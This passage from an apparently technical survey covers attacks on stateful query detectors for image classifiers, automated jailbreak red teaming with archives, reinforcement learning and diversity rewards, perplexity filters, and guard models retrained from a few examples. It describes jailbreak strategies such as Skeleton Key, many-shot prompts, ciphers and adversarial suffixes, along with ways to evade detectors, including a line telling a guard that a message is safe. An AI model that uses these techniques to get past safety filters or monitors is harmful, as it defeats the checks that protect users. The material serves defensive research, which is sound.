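An attacker learns from every rejection that a query was too close to an earlier one. Feng and colleagues used this to attack stateful detectors without knowing how the detectors worked. The attacker first learns how far apart the queries have to be, then makes the noise and the steps in the search large enough to keep that distance, and replaces any query that the detector still rejects. Chen and colleagues had considered such leaks, but thought an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn how their feature extractor worked, whereas an attacker trying to evade Blacklight needs to learn only how far apart queries must be.

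Feng and colleagues adapted six existing attacks in this way. NES and Square use the classifier's probabilities, while the other four use only its labels. None of the six succeeded against Blacklight before the change. The table shows the adapted attacks' success rates and the average number of queries per successful attack on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photos in 1,000 classes.

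| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success, ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| QEBA | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 |
| SurFree | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

They also tested PIHA, which hashes coarser visual features. Success rates there rose from between 0% and 39% to between 46% and 100%.

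The extra queries cost little. NES needs about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence and about 1,500 with Blacklight, which adds less than a dollar at commercial prices. The largest increase was about $18, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet. But these figures cover only the price of successful searches. A provider could also suspend accounts with many rejected queries, which would add the cost of flagged queries discussed earlier.

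Making the detector stricter didn't stop the attacks. When Feng and colleagues lowered the share of common hashes needed for a match from 50% to 30%, false positives rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. The attacks spaced their queries further apart and still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with PIHA left success rates between 63% and 95%.

Newer attacks use so many fewer queries that their ordinary versions could evade the per-account detector with 2 to 21 accounts. Square needed an average of 67 queries and two accounts. Its figures are lower than those in the original 2019 test partly because Square accepts any wrong label, whereas the attacks in that test had to produce a chosen one.

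Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on text. Against an attack that replaces words with synonyms, Blacklight reduced the success rate from 100% to 0%, and spacing the queries raised it back to 78%. But the attacker had to change 20% of the words on average, which may matter more in a text than small changes do in a photo.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

A larger matching distance, like a larger blacklist radius, catches more attacks but adds false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit on how well any detector based on query similarity can do.

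They assume that the attacker takes an image with $d$ pixel values and adds random noise $\delta$, with standard deviation $\beta$ on each value. The feature extractor $H$ may stretch or shrink distances between images, but only within fixed limits:

$$K_L\lVert x-y\rVert \le \lVert H(x)-H(y)\rVert \le K_U\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Two images match if their features are within $\tau$ of each other. The noisy copy can therefore match the original only if $\lVert\delta\rVert\le\tau/K_L$. Unrelated images match whenever they are within $\tau/K_U$ of each other, so a low false-positive rate $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ keeps $\tau$ small. If $M$ is the average distance between unrelated images, Markov's inequality gives $\tau\le K_U M/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$. Together these limit the detection rate:

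$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le \Pr\left(\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right).$$

More noise lowers this limit and accepting more false positives raises it, but the limit is very loose. The noise typically has length $\beta\sqrt d$, so the right-hand side stays close to 1 unless the noise is about as large as the distance between two unrelated images. For a CIFAR-10 photo, noise with $\beta=0.05$ has a length of about 2.8, while two photos that differ by 0.2 on every value are 11 apart. Changing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% moves the limit on $\lVert\delta\rVert$ by less than 1%.

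The assumptions also exclude many real detectors. A continuous feature extractor that reduces 3,072 numbers to 256 must give some different images the same features, so $K_L$ over all possible images is zero and the theorem sets no limit. The assumptions exclude Blacklight because its hashes aren't continuous.

The theorem's false-positive rate is for a single pair of images. A real detector compares each query with all the queries it has stored, so chance matches add up, as they do with a long blacklist. The theorem also applies to each attack query separately, so it doesn't limit detectors that combine evidence from many queries.

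The better evidence for the trade-off comes from experiments by Hooda and colleagues, who varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and found that higher detection always came with more false positives. Spacing the queries further apart made the trade-off worse for the defender, but it also weakened the attack, because directions estimated from noisier queries increased the classifier's error less.

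### Judging the whole search

Even widely spaced attack queries are more similar to one another than unrelated photos are. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combine this weak evidence over the whole search. Their system links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the two are more similar than ordinary images are likely to be. An attacker's queries gradually form a large connected group, while most ordinary queries stay isolated or form small groups.

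A group's score is the sum of the similarities along its links. If an attacker sends 300 queries and each shares 20% of its hashes with an earlier one, no pair comes near Blacklight's threshold, but the group scores about 60. Two nearly identical holiday photos score just under 1. Making the queries less similar lowers the value of each link, but it usually also lengthens the search, which adds links.

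The system uses a statistical test to find groups with unusually high scores. A neural network then checks whether a group has the branching shape of a search. Without this check, the false-positive rate in one set of tests rose from zero to 5.3%.

The spaced attacks of Feng and colleagues succeeded against the system 4% of the time on average over four datasets, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The main exceptions were on CIFAR-10, where Square succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. On some photos these attacks finished within ten queries, too few for the neural network, which examines only groups of more than 15. The system took about 20 queries to detect an ordinary attack, while Blacklight and PIHA took about five.

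Using sequences also reduced false positives on legitimate images that resemble one another. Li, Zhang and colleagues sent the frames of 100 random videos of people's faces as separate queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged 32% of the frames and PIHA 24%, while the new system flagged 0.23%. Blacklight had much lower false-positive rates in other tests, but those tests used mostly unrelated photos, so the rates are a poor guide to how it would perform on a service that receives video or bursts of photos.

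The 4% figure is probably optimistic, because Feng and colleagues designed the spacing attack to evade pairwise comparisons. An attacker who knew about the groups might try to break the links between parts of a search, or make the search's shape look more ordinary. The neural network also trained on examples of the same six attacks used in the tests.

### Looking for a trend in the answers

A security camera can send hundreds of similar images without any attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to distinguish such streams from an attacker's search using the classifier's output probabilities (soft labels) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. In a search, each query depends on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift as the attacker makes progress. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for camera images to vary without a trend.

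Their detector first collects groups of similar queries. It uses coarser rounding than Blacklight and adds secret randomness to make the threshold harder to learn. It can afford more false matches here because a second phase checks each group. That phase follows the probability of the label that the classifier gave to the first image in the group, and applies the Ljung–Box test:

$$Q=n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{h}\frac{\hat\rho_k^2}{n-k}.$$

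Here $n$ is the number of queries, $\hat\rho_k$ is the correlation between probabilities $k$ queries apart, and $h$ is the largest gap considered. The detector waits for at least 15 similar queries before testing, then reports an attack if independent probabilities would have less than a 2.5% chance of producing such a large $Q$. With 15 queries and $h=1$, the correlation between neighbouring probabilities has to exceed about 0.53 for the detector to report an attack.

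Lee and colleagues tested sequences of 50 queries on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their detector caught all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and flagged none of the benign sequences, which consisted of camera sequences, noisy copies of one photo, or random photos. The detector Blacklight also caught every attack, but it flagged 196 of the 200 camera sequences. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to avoid these false positives, it caught only 53 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

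In longer streams that mixed attack queries with ordinary ones, the new detector found nearly all the attack queries, with average false-positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. The 6% is hard to compare with other detectors' rates because the paper defines the rate once as a share of ordinary queries and once as a share of flagged queries. These streams also contained the camera images in random order, which would remove any trend. Shown in order, frames of a sunset or of a person walking towards the camera could well produce a steady drift in the probabilities.

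The evidence that the defence works against attackers who adapt is weaker. Lee and colleagues tried spaced versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack on 20 photos from each dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But their versions also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%, so their attacks may have been weaker than Feng's. The test covered only the first phase, so it doesn't show whether an attacker could hide the trend, for example by changing the order of queries that don't depend on one another. An attack that finishes in fewer than 15 queries also escapes detection.

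### Varied searches and varied attacks

Stateful detectors depend on how much the queries in a search differ, while blacklists depend on how much the finished attacks differ. Either kind of variety can be high while the other is low.

Suppose an attacker starts with 200 unrelated photos and runs an ordinary search of 1,000 queries on each. The finished images differ about as much as the photos do, so an approximate blacklist probably needs 200 entries. But nearly every query has close copies among the stored queries, so Blacklight would reject most of them. The mean pairwise distance across all 200,000 queries would be misleadingly high, because only about one pair in 200 comes from the same photo. The distance from each query to its nearest neighbour would reveal the searches.

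Now suppose the attacker starts with a single photo $x_0$, spaces the queries widely and repeats the search until 200 attempts have succeeded. A detector that compares pairs might notice very little. But each finished image has to stay within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the photo, so for any two of them

$$\lVert x-y\rVert\le\lVert x-x_0\rVert+\lVert x_0-y\rVert\le 2\varepsilon.$$

If no pixel value may change by more than 0.05, two finished images made from the same original can't differ by more than 0.1 on any value. A blacklist that compares images by their largest difference on any value, with a matching radius of 0.1, can block all 200 images with one entry.

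Both kinds of variety can be high if the attacker doesn't need to stay near a particular input. Seed-Explore-Exploit, for example, deliberately spreads out its probes. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who will accept any misclassified image can send ordinary photos until the classifier makes a mistake. With their 92% accurate classifier, this takes about 13 tries on average, and the photos needn't resemble one another.

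Stateful detectors also miss attacks built on a substitute model. To counter this, Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on adversarial examples made against other models. Its error rate fell from 74% to 14% on images from one such attack and from 59% to 16% on images from another, but rose from 8% to 15% on unaltered photos.

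## Generating many different jailbreak prompts

Jailbreak prompts can present the same harmful request as a story, a translation exercise or a memo from a supposed official. Developers try to find these prompts before attackers do, which is called red teaming. If a red team finds one trick a thousand times, the developer learns about only one weakness, so red teams try to produce varied prompts. Developers can also use the prompts to train filters. In most automated methods, one language model writes the prompts and another, the judge, scores how harmful the target model's responses are.

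### Searching with an archive

Quality-diversity search keeps the best prompt of each kind, whereas an ordinary search keeps only the best prompt overall. The usual algorithm is MAP-Elites, which a 2024 method called Rainbow Teaming applied to jailbreaks. It stores prompts in an archive, a grid of attack styles and categories of harm like the one that Wang and colleagues use to measure coverage. Their grid has 11 styles and 14 categories, or 154 cells. The search repeats four steps:

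1. It picks a stored prompt and a cell to aim for.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell's style and category. This step is called mutation.
3. The target model answers the new prompt. Judge models score the answer and label the prompt with a style and a category.
4. The new prompt goes into the cell that matches its labels if that cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score. Otherwise the search discards it.

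Here is an invented archive with three styles and two categories, before and after a round of four rewrites. Each number is the stored prompt's score, from 0 for a safe response to 1 for a clearly harmful one.

| Style | Fraud, before | Fraud, after | Privacy, before | Privacy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hypotheticals | 0.55 | 0.60 | empty | 0.45 |
| Misspellings | empty | empty | 0.20 | 0.20 |

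The search first rewrites the role-play prompt about fraud as a hypothetical about privacy, which scores 0.45 and fills an empty cell. A second rewrite of the same prompt, as role play about privacy, scores 0.65 and replaces the prompt that scored 0.30. The third rewrite turns the hypothetical about fraud into role play. It scores 0.70, but the search discards it because its cell already holds a prompt that scored 0.80. The fourth was meant to be a misspelled prompt about fraud, but the model spelled everything correctly. The judge labels it a hypothetical, and it scores 0.60, so it replaces the prompt that scored 0.55.

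The archive now covers five of the six cells instead of four, and its scores add up to 2.70 instead of 1.85. The search discarded a prompt that scored 0.70 and kept one that scored 0.20 because it compares prompts only within the same cell. A search for the highest score alone would have kept only the 0.80 prompt and given no information about privacy or misspellings.

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels each cell by strategy and encoding, which also lets defenders group the attacks and decide which to deal with first. A full archive can still contain similar prompts. *T-MAP* (2026), which uses an archive to attack AI agents, warns that coverage is not a definitive measure of diversity, and separately compares the prompts' wording, their meaning and the actions they lead to. The grid also limits the search to kinds of attack that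 someone thought of in advance. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) uses no grid and groups prompts by how similar their text is.

### Mutation with personas

Deng and colleagues added their personas to RainbowPlus, a search of this type. Some were experts with a motive, and others were ordinary users with a job, a family and a home town.

The experiments tested the method on six models, starting from up to 150 harmful requests. Without personas, 15.3% of attacks succeeded. A fixed "historical revisionist" persona raised this to 25.7%, while two ordinary-user personas, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, lowered it slightly, to 14.3% and 13.3%. Using one expert persona for every prompt also made the wording less varied.

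Generating personas during the search avoided this loss. For each prompt, a language model generates a new persona, a judge rates how well the current and new personas suit the prompt, and the search keeps the higher-rated one. Ties go to the new persona, which helps keep the search from settling on a single character. Attacks using generated expert personas succeeded 22.3% of the time and had a diversity score of 0.63, compared with 0.59 without personas. Attacks using generated ordinary-user personas had the highest diversity score, 0.67, but succeeded only 16.0% of the time.

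The diversity score counts shared single words, so part of the gain may only be the vocabulary that each new character brings.

### Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

Testers can also train a model to write attacks. In reinforcement learning, the attacker model writes prompts, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to write prompts like those with high rewards. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares prompts written for the same request. If prompt $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its training weight is

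$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of 16 prompts succeed and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each success has a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. A success with a new trick gets exactly the same weight as a success with a trick the attacker has used a thousand times.

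On average, training therefore favours any trick that succeeds more often than the rest of the group. It discourages a trick that works half the time if another works 60% of the time. Suppose the two tricks start with equal shares of the prompts, and each round multiplies a trick's share by its success rate. After $n$ rounds, the ratio of the better trick's share to the other's is $(0.6/0.5)^n$, so the better trick makes up 86% of the prompts after ten rounds and more than 97% after twenty. Real training is less regular, but a small advantage can build up in the same way.

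Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reported this narrowing in *Learning to Attack and Defend* when they trained attackers with GRPO. Their reward also covered the quality of the prompt, but one attacker still came to frame nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel.

One attempt to restore variety added an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of the next word less predictable. The average embedding distance between prompts for the same request rose from 0.30 to 0.34, but the success rate fell from 84% to 73%. The more random wording did not lead the attacker to a new strategy. Its prompts now mentioned screenplays, documentaries and training courses as well as novels, but they still placed the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A stronger bonus made the text incoherent. A second method, which balances changes in predictability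 during training, left the success rate and embedding distance almost unchanged.

### How much variety training removes

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured the loss of diversity in three training runs. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a smaller open model. In each round, the attacker trained twice, then the defender trained once on the attacks that had succeeded. For each of its updates, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests. Its only reward was the judge's verdict of success or failure.

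After every update, the attacker also wrote eight prompts for each of 26 other requests. For each request $b$, Tava computed $d_b$, the mean embedding distance between its prompts, and compared the totals before and after training:

$$\text{ADR}=\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

An attack diversity retention (ADR) of 0.75 means that the attacker has lost a quarter of its original spread. Before training, Tava decided to count a run as narrowed only if the whole 95% interval for ADR lay below 0.75 and the attacks had become more successful. All three runs met this criterion after 12 rounds, or 24 attacker updates.

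| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR (95% interval) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) |
| ADR for prompts of similar length | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 0.68 (0.54–0.751) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) |
| Success on the first try, before and after | 4%, 85% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 77% |

The attackers eventually lost 37% to 39% of their diversity, but in two runs it first rose well above its starting level. After four rounds, run 1's diversity was still at 1.08 although its success rate had already reached 42%, so a short test could have missed the decline.

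Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from prompt length. Longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, even before training, and in two of the runs the prompts roughly doubled in length. Among prompts of similar length, the loss was about 30%. The intervals for that comparison all lie below 1 but have upper ends above 0.75, so the evidence for some loss is stronger than the evidence for a loss of more than a quarter.

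The intervals show how much the result depends on the choice of the 26 requests, but not how much it varies between training runs. Three runs with the same test requests are weak evidence about other models. Tava also chose the stopping point after seeing that the latest intervals had fallen below 0.75 in every run, which makes the final figures somewhat optimistic. ADR is also based on mean pairwise distance, which can fail to reflect how prompts are grouped.

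As variety fell, the share of successful attacks automatically labelled as fictional or hypothetical framing rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while the share labelled as requests to put the content into another format fell from 53% to 16%. The runs differed considerably. At the end of run 1, 79% of successes were hypothetical, but in run 3 only 32% were, and two other families still had large shares.

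Even the narrowed attackers produced few near-duplicates. The share of prompts above a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.95 rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%. An approximate blacklist with that radius would therefore still miss most of the prompts, but a filter that recognised hypothetical framing could block a majority of the successful ones in two runs.

### Where the narrowing starts

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether the defender's training caused the loss by closing off one trick after another. In one run with a defender that never changed, the attacker narrowed sooner, reaching an ADR of 0.50 after 12 updates, compared with 0.89 for an attacker facing a defender that also trained. After 24 updates the two were close, at 0.52 and 0.55. Training the defender may have delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

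A third run halved the attacker's learning rate, so each update changed the attacker less. After 12 updates it had kept almost all its diversity, but only 16% of its attacks succeeded, compared with 50% and 61% in the other runs. When Tava compared the runs at success rates between 50% and 60%, the slower run's ADR was 0.71, compared with 0.64 when the defender was fixed and 0.87 when both models trained. Slower training therefore seems partly to delay the loss of diversity.

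In the three earlier runs, successful attacks were less diverse than the full set of attacks at each of the 72 updates, as measured by the distance between prompts. Prompts that most resembled an earlier success succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than others. By the end of the run with a training defender, 83% to 88% of prompts began with the same four words. These prompts succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. The rest received negative training weights on average, as the simple model above predicts.

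A filter that matches those four words would catch most of this attacker's prompts, but a small change to the opening would defeat it, and legitimate messages might begin the same way. The prompts otherwise shared very little wording. The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed during training, so a filter that compares wording might miss the loss of variety visible in the embeddings.

Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The runs with fixed and training defenders had the same settings for the first two updates, yet their ADR already differed by then, at 1.07 and 0.92. Tava also didn't change the reward, so the cause is only inferred from the pattern.

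### Rewarding variety

Wang and colleagues build the archive into the reward. They ask the attacker for a particular category $c$ and style $s$, and reward prompt $x$ with

$$r(c,s,x)=p(c)\,p(s)\,r(x),$$

where $r(x)$ is the score for a harmful response and $p(c)$ and $p(s)$ are the judges' confidence that the attack has the requested category and style. Suppose the attacker should write a misspelled prompt but writes an effective role-play prompt instead. With $r(x)=0.9$, $p(c)=0.9$ and $p(s)=0.05$, its reward is only 0.04. A properly misspelled prompt with $r(x)=0.5$ and $p(s)=0.9$ gets 0.41. They also train four attackers and give each its own styles, so that no single model has to master all eleven.

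The table shows the share of the 154 cells that different methods filled when attacking three open models.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before reinforcement learning | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Reward for success alone | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Training on success alone reduced the number of cells the attackers covered, although it raised the sum of the scores. Training with GFlowNets instead aims to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt that scores 0.4 should appear half as often as one that scores 0.8, rather than disappearing. This improved coverage without using the grid.

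The comparison favours the new method because the attackers were trained to fill the same grid used to score them. When another judge model relabelled the styles, the ranking stayed the same and the sum of scores fell only modestly. The results are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the first judge, but this check doesn't show how the method would perform with different categories.

Other methods reward novelty, measured as a new prompt's distance from earlier ones. Simple embedding distance can be misleading because the subject of a request affects the embedding much more than the jailbreak strategy does. In tests for *CoFiBreak*, two prompts with the same request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the request lowered it to 0.35. *CoFiBreak* therefore removes the part of the embedding that identifies the request,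 then rewards distance from other prompts in the group and from a store of earlier ones.

It also rewards rare strategies. For an attack that uses only strategy $k$, this reward is $-\log\bar p_k$, where $\bar p_k$ is the strategy's share among the group's sufficiently effective attacks. If one strategy accounts for 90% of the uses and another for 10%, their rewards are about 0.1 and 2.3. Attacks below an effectiveness threshold get no reward for variety, since otherwise the attacker could earn it with unusual prompts that don't work.

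In a small test with that threshold, 67% of 30 requests succeeded on the first try and the diversity score was 0.26. Setting the threshold to zero raised diversity to 0.32 but lowered first-try success to 41%. Removing the reward for distance lowered diversity to 0.18, and removing the reward for rare strategies lowered it to 0.24. Both changes also lowered first-try success, so variety and success don't always conflict. In the full test, *CoFiBreak* had about twice the diversity of SEMA, an attacker trained for success, with a similar success rate against the model used in training.

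Two other projects had more trouble with diversity rewards. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains attackers to write prompt injections, found that the attackers could satisfy these rewards by rewording a few strategies, so it instead rewards strategies not yet covered. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that adding a diversity reward sometimes improved both the variety and the success of attacks, but it made training unstable and completely ruined some attackers.

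None of this shows how much a diversity reward would have reduced the 37% to 39% loss in Tava's runs. *CoFiBreak* attacks over several turns of conversation, uses different models and measures diversity differently. Training the same attacker and defender with and without the reward would give a clearer answer.

### What many tries are worth

Varied prompts also give an attacker more chances. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

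$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p=0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% after ten tries, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. A model that resists 99% of attacks can therefore still fail against an attacker who keeps trying, unless the service limits the number of tries.

Variants of the same trick tend to succeed or fail together, so they raise the chance of a success less than prompts that use different tricks. Suppose 100 prompts use only five tricks, all 20 prompts for a trick have the same outcome, and each trick independently has a 1% chance of working. The chance of at least one success is then $1-0.99^5$, or 4.9%. If all 100 prompts use the same trick, the chance is only 1%.

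Differences between requests have a similar effect. If one request in ten has a 10% chance of success per try and the model always refuses the others, the average chance is still 1%. But 100 tries will succeed for only about 10% of requests, because extra tries don't help with the others. Applying the formula to the average $p$ overstates the result whenever requests differ in difficulty.

*CoFiBreak* shows the difference in tests against Claude Opus 4.6 on 520 requests. Among the other attackers tested, Crescendo escalates gradually over a conversation, AutoDAN-Turbo draws on a library of strategies, and ADV-LLM is a trained attacker whose prompts had by far the lowest diversity score. The third column applies the formula to the success rate for one try.

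| Attacker | One try | Ten tries if independent | Ten tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 0.8% | 8% | 1.9% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 2.7% | 24% | 24% |
| SEMA | 4.4% | 36% | 24% |
| Crescendo | 7.3% | 53% | 36% |
| *CoFiBreak* | 27.9% | 96% | 71% |

ADV-LLM gained little from ten tries, which fits its repetitive prompts, though its figure for one try is based on only about four successes. *CoFiBreak* also fell well short of the formula's prediction, and its ten tries helped only about as much as four independent ones, despite its high diversity score. Some requests were probably much harder than others, and varying the prompts can't remove that difference.

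A test that allows many tries can hide an attacker's lack of variety. In the final measurements, all three of Tava's narrowed attackers succeeded on each of the 26 requests within eight tries, because the tricks they used most worked so often. Their narrowness would matter only once a filter blocked those tricks.

To see how much diversity could matter, suppose an attacker sends 100 jailbreak prompts, each with an independent 1% chance of success, and a filter blocks the most common trick. If 80 of the prompts use that trick, the attacker's chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 18%. If 20 use it, the chance falls only to 55%.

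### Perplexity filters

Some early automated jailbreaks added a string of apparently random words and symbols, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request. An optimisation program chose the string to make the model more likely to comply. Attackers can generate huge numbers of these suffixes, which makes a blacklist nearly useless. But their shared weakness is that they don't look like ordinary language.

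A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is. A language model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives the probability of each token $x_t$ after those before it. The perplexity of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big).$$

Perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000. The filter blocks text whose perplexity is above a threshold, so it can stop a thousand different random-looking suffixes even if none of them were known beforehand. It may also block legitimate text to which the model assigns a low probability, such as unusual code or text in a rare language.

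Because perplexity is an average, ordinary text can hide a short improbable passage. If a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000 is attached to 200 tokens with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 33. A defender can score short stretches separately, but then each message has more chances to trigger a false positive. Liao and Sun (2024), in *AmpleGCG*, trained a model to generate hundreds of suffixes for a request, and their attacks got past a perplexity filter about 80% of the time.

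Since then, many attacks have used fluent text instead. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, still list perplexity filtering among three commonly used defences, but they also describe a move in suffix research from gibberish towards more fluent and readable text. Bullwinkel and colleagues include fluency directly in the attacker's reward. Their score for a prompt is

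$$\frac{f\,(c+h)}{200},$$

where $f$ measures how faithful it is to the request, $c$ how well it follows the assigned strategy, and $h$ how coherent and fluent it is, each from 0 to 10. An incoherent prompt with $h=0$ can earn at most half the full score. Their training also penalises the attacker for moving too far from the original language model, which should help to keep its writing natural.

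Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test these prompts against a perplexity filter, but one probably wouldn't catch many of them. A language model generated the prompts by selecting likely next words, and those words will usually have a high probability under another language model too. A threshold low enough to block such prompts would also block much of what ordinary users write.

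## Learning to block a family from a few examples

Defenders can use a language model to write hundreds of jailbreaks, just as attackers can. The defender catches an attack that worked, has a model write many similar ones (a step researchers call proliferation), and trains a filter on them. Proliferation produces more examples of a strategy that attackers already use, whereas red teams look for strategies that nobody has tried yet.

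The filter is usually a guard model, a separate classifier that screens a language model's inputs or outputs. Guard models are small compared with the models they protect, so a developer can retrain one within hours without changing the main model.

### One example of each strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced RapidResponseBench, a benchmark for this approach. It covered six jailbreak strategies, each in a known form and a variant. The defender could observe a few examples of the known form, but none of the variant.

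| Strategy | Known form | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target complies | Also translates some words, misspells others and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the target to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin by agreeing |
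| Many-shot jailbreaking | Puts many examples of harmful answers before the request | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Works towards the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Uses a Caesar cipher or character codes | Uses Morse code |

The targets were GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 screening the inputs. For proliferation, Peng and colleagues gave another model, Llama-3.1-70B, an observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model summarised the strategy and then applied it to the new request. They did this 1,000 times per strategy and tried five ways of using the results:

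- They fine-tuned the guard, meaning that they trained it further, on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless prompts.
- A language model wrote a regular expression for each jailbreak, and revised it if it also matched known harmless prompts.
- They trained a simple classifier on the prompts' embeddings.
- They left the guard's parameters alone and added the five most similar known jailbreaks to its instructions each time.
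- A language model wrote short reminders to append to suspicious messages, so that the target would refuse the jailbreak but still answer similar harmless requests.

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. After training on one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the known forms and more than 15-fold on the unseen variants. Regular expressions also did well on the known forms, with a more than 15-fold reduction, but they lost much more of their effect on the variants. They have the same weakness as byte signatures, since a pattern that matches a request to complete a Python script may not match a request to complete a paragraph. The embedding classifier also did considerably worse on the variants.

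The 240-fold figure is less precise than it looks. The test of known forms included at most 1,800 attempts across the three models, so at most about seven could have succeeded after the fine-tuning. A few more successes would have changed the factor a lot.

Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned guard's threshold so that the system refused as many training prompts as before. Refusals of harmless test prompts then rose only slightly. But the harmless training and test prompts both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and Peng and colleagues think the guard partly adapted to it. The guard might produce more false positives on a service with different users.

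### Why the generated variants help

When the guard was fine-tuned without generated variants, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average over known and unseen forms. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants for each strategy, the success rate fell to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues repeated the observed jailbreaks in the first case to make the two training sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples and not from extra training.

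A guard trained on one prompt a thousand times can learn the prompt's subject or exact wording, neither of which helps much against the next attack. Proliferation changes the request but keeps the strategy, so the strategy is the main thing the examples have in common. The regular expressions and the embedding classifier gained less, and attack success rates fell by about half.

Using a better model to write the variants also helped, but less than adding more variants did. Among models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, switching from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40% but made little difference to the other defences.

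Some of the generated examples were poor. One was supposed to use the Skeleton Key strategy to ask for a bomb, but it asked for a household device that could warn the neighbours of an emergency. The training data still labelled it a jailbreak. A guard can learn the strategy from such an example, but it may also learn to block harmless requests that have the same form.

### What the attacker gets before the update

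RapidResponseBench assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after sending it. The attacker therefore always gets some harmful output, and the amount depends on how long the developer takes to respond.

The attacker in the first section has 200 variants and a 10% chance of discovery at each use, which allows about 2,000 uses against an exact blacklist. If the defender retrains a guard immediately after the first discovery, and one in 15 of the remaining variants still works, the attacker gets only about 10 uses before the discovery and 130 after it, even if the defender never retrains again. But if retraining takes 20 hours and the attacker sends 100 prompts an hour, the attacker can get all 2,000 uses before the new guard is ready.

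Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response mainly for misuse in which each failure does little harm or the attacker has to work with the model for a long time. They say it may not be enough on its own if a single answer could cause serious damage.

The benchmark's attackers also didn't adapt to the defence. Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and they acknowledge that attackers who knew about the method might design new strategies to evade it. Such attackers might try to manipulate the guard directly, as one of the team's own attacks did. Plain many-shot jailbreaking never got past Llama Guard 2, so the team added a sentence to each message telling the guard that the message was safe, and this worked. Guards that are language models can be vulnerable to instructions in the text they screen.

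### New variants and new families

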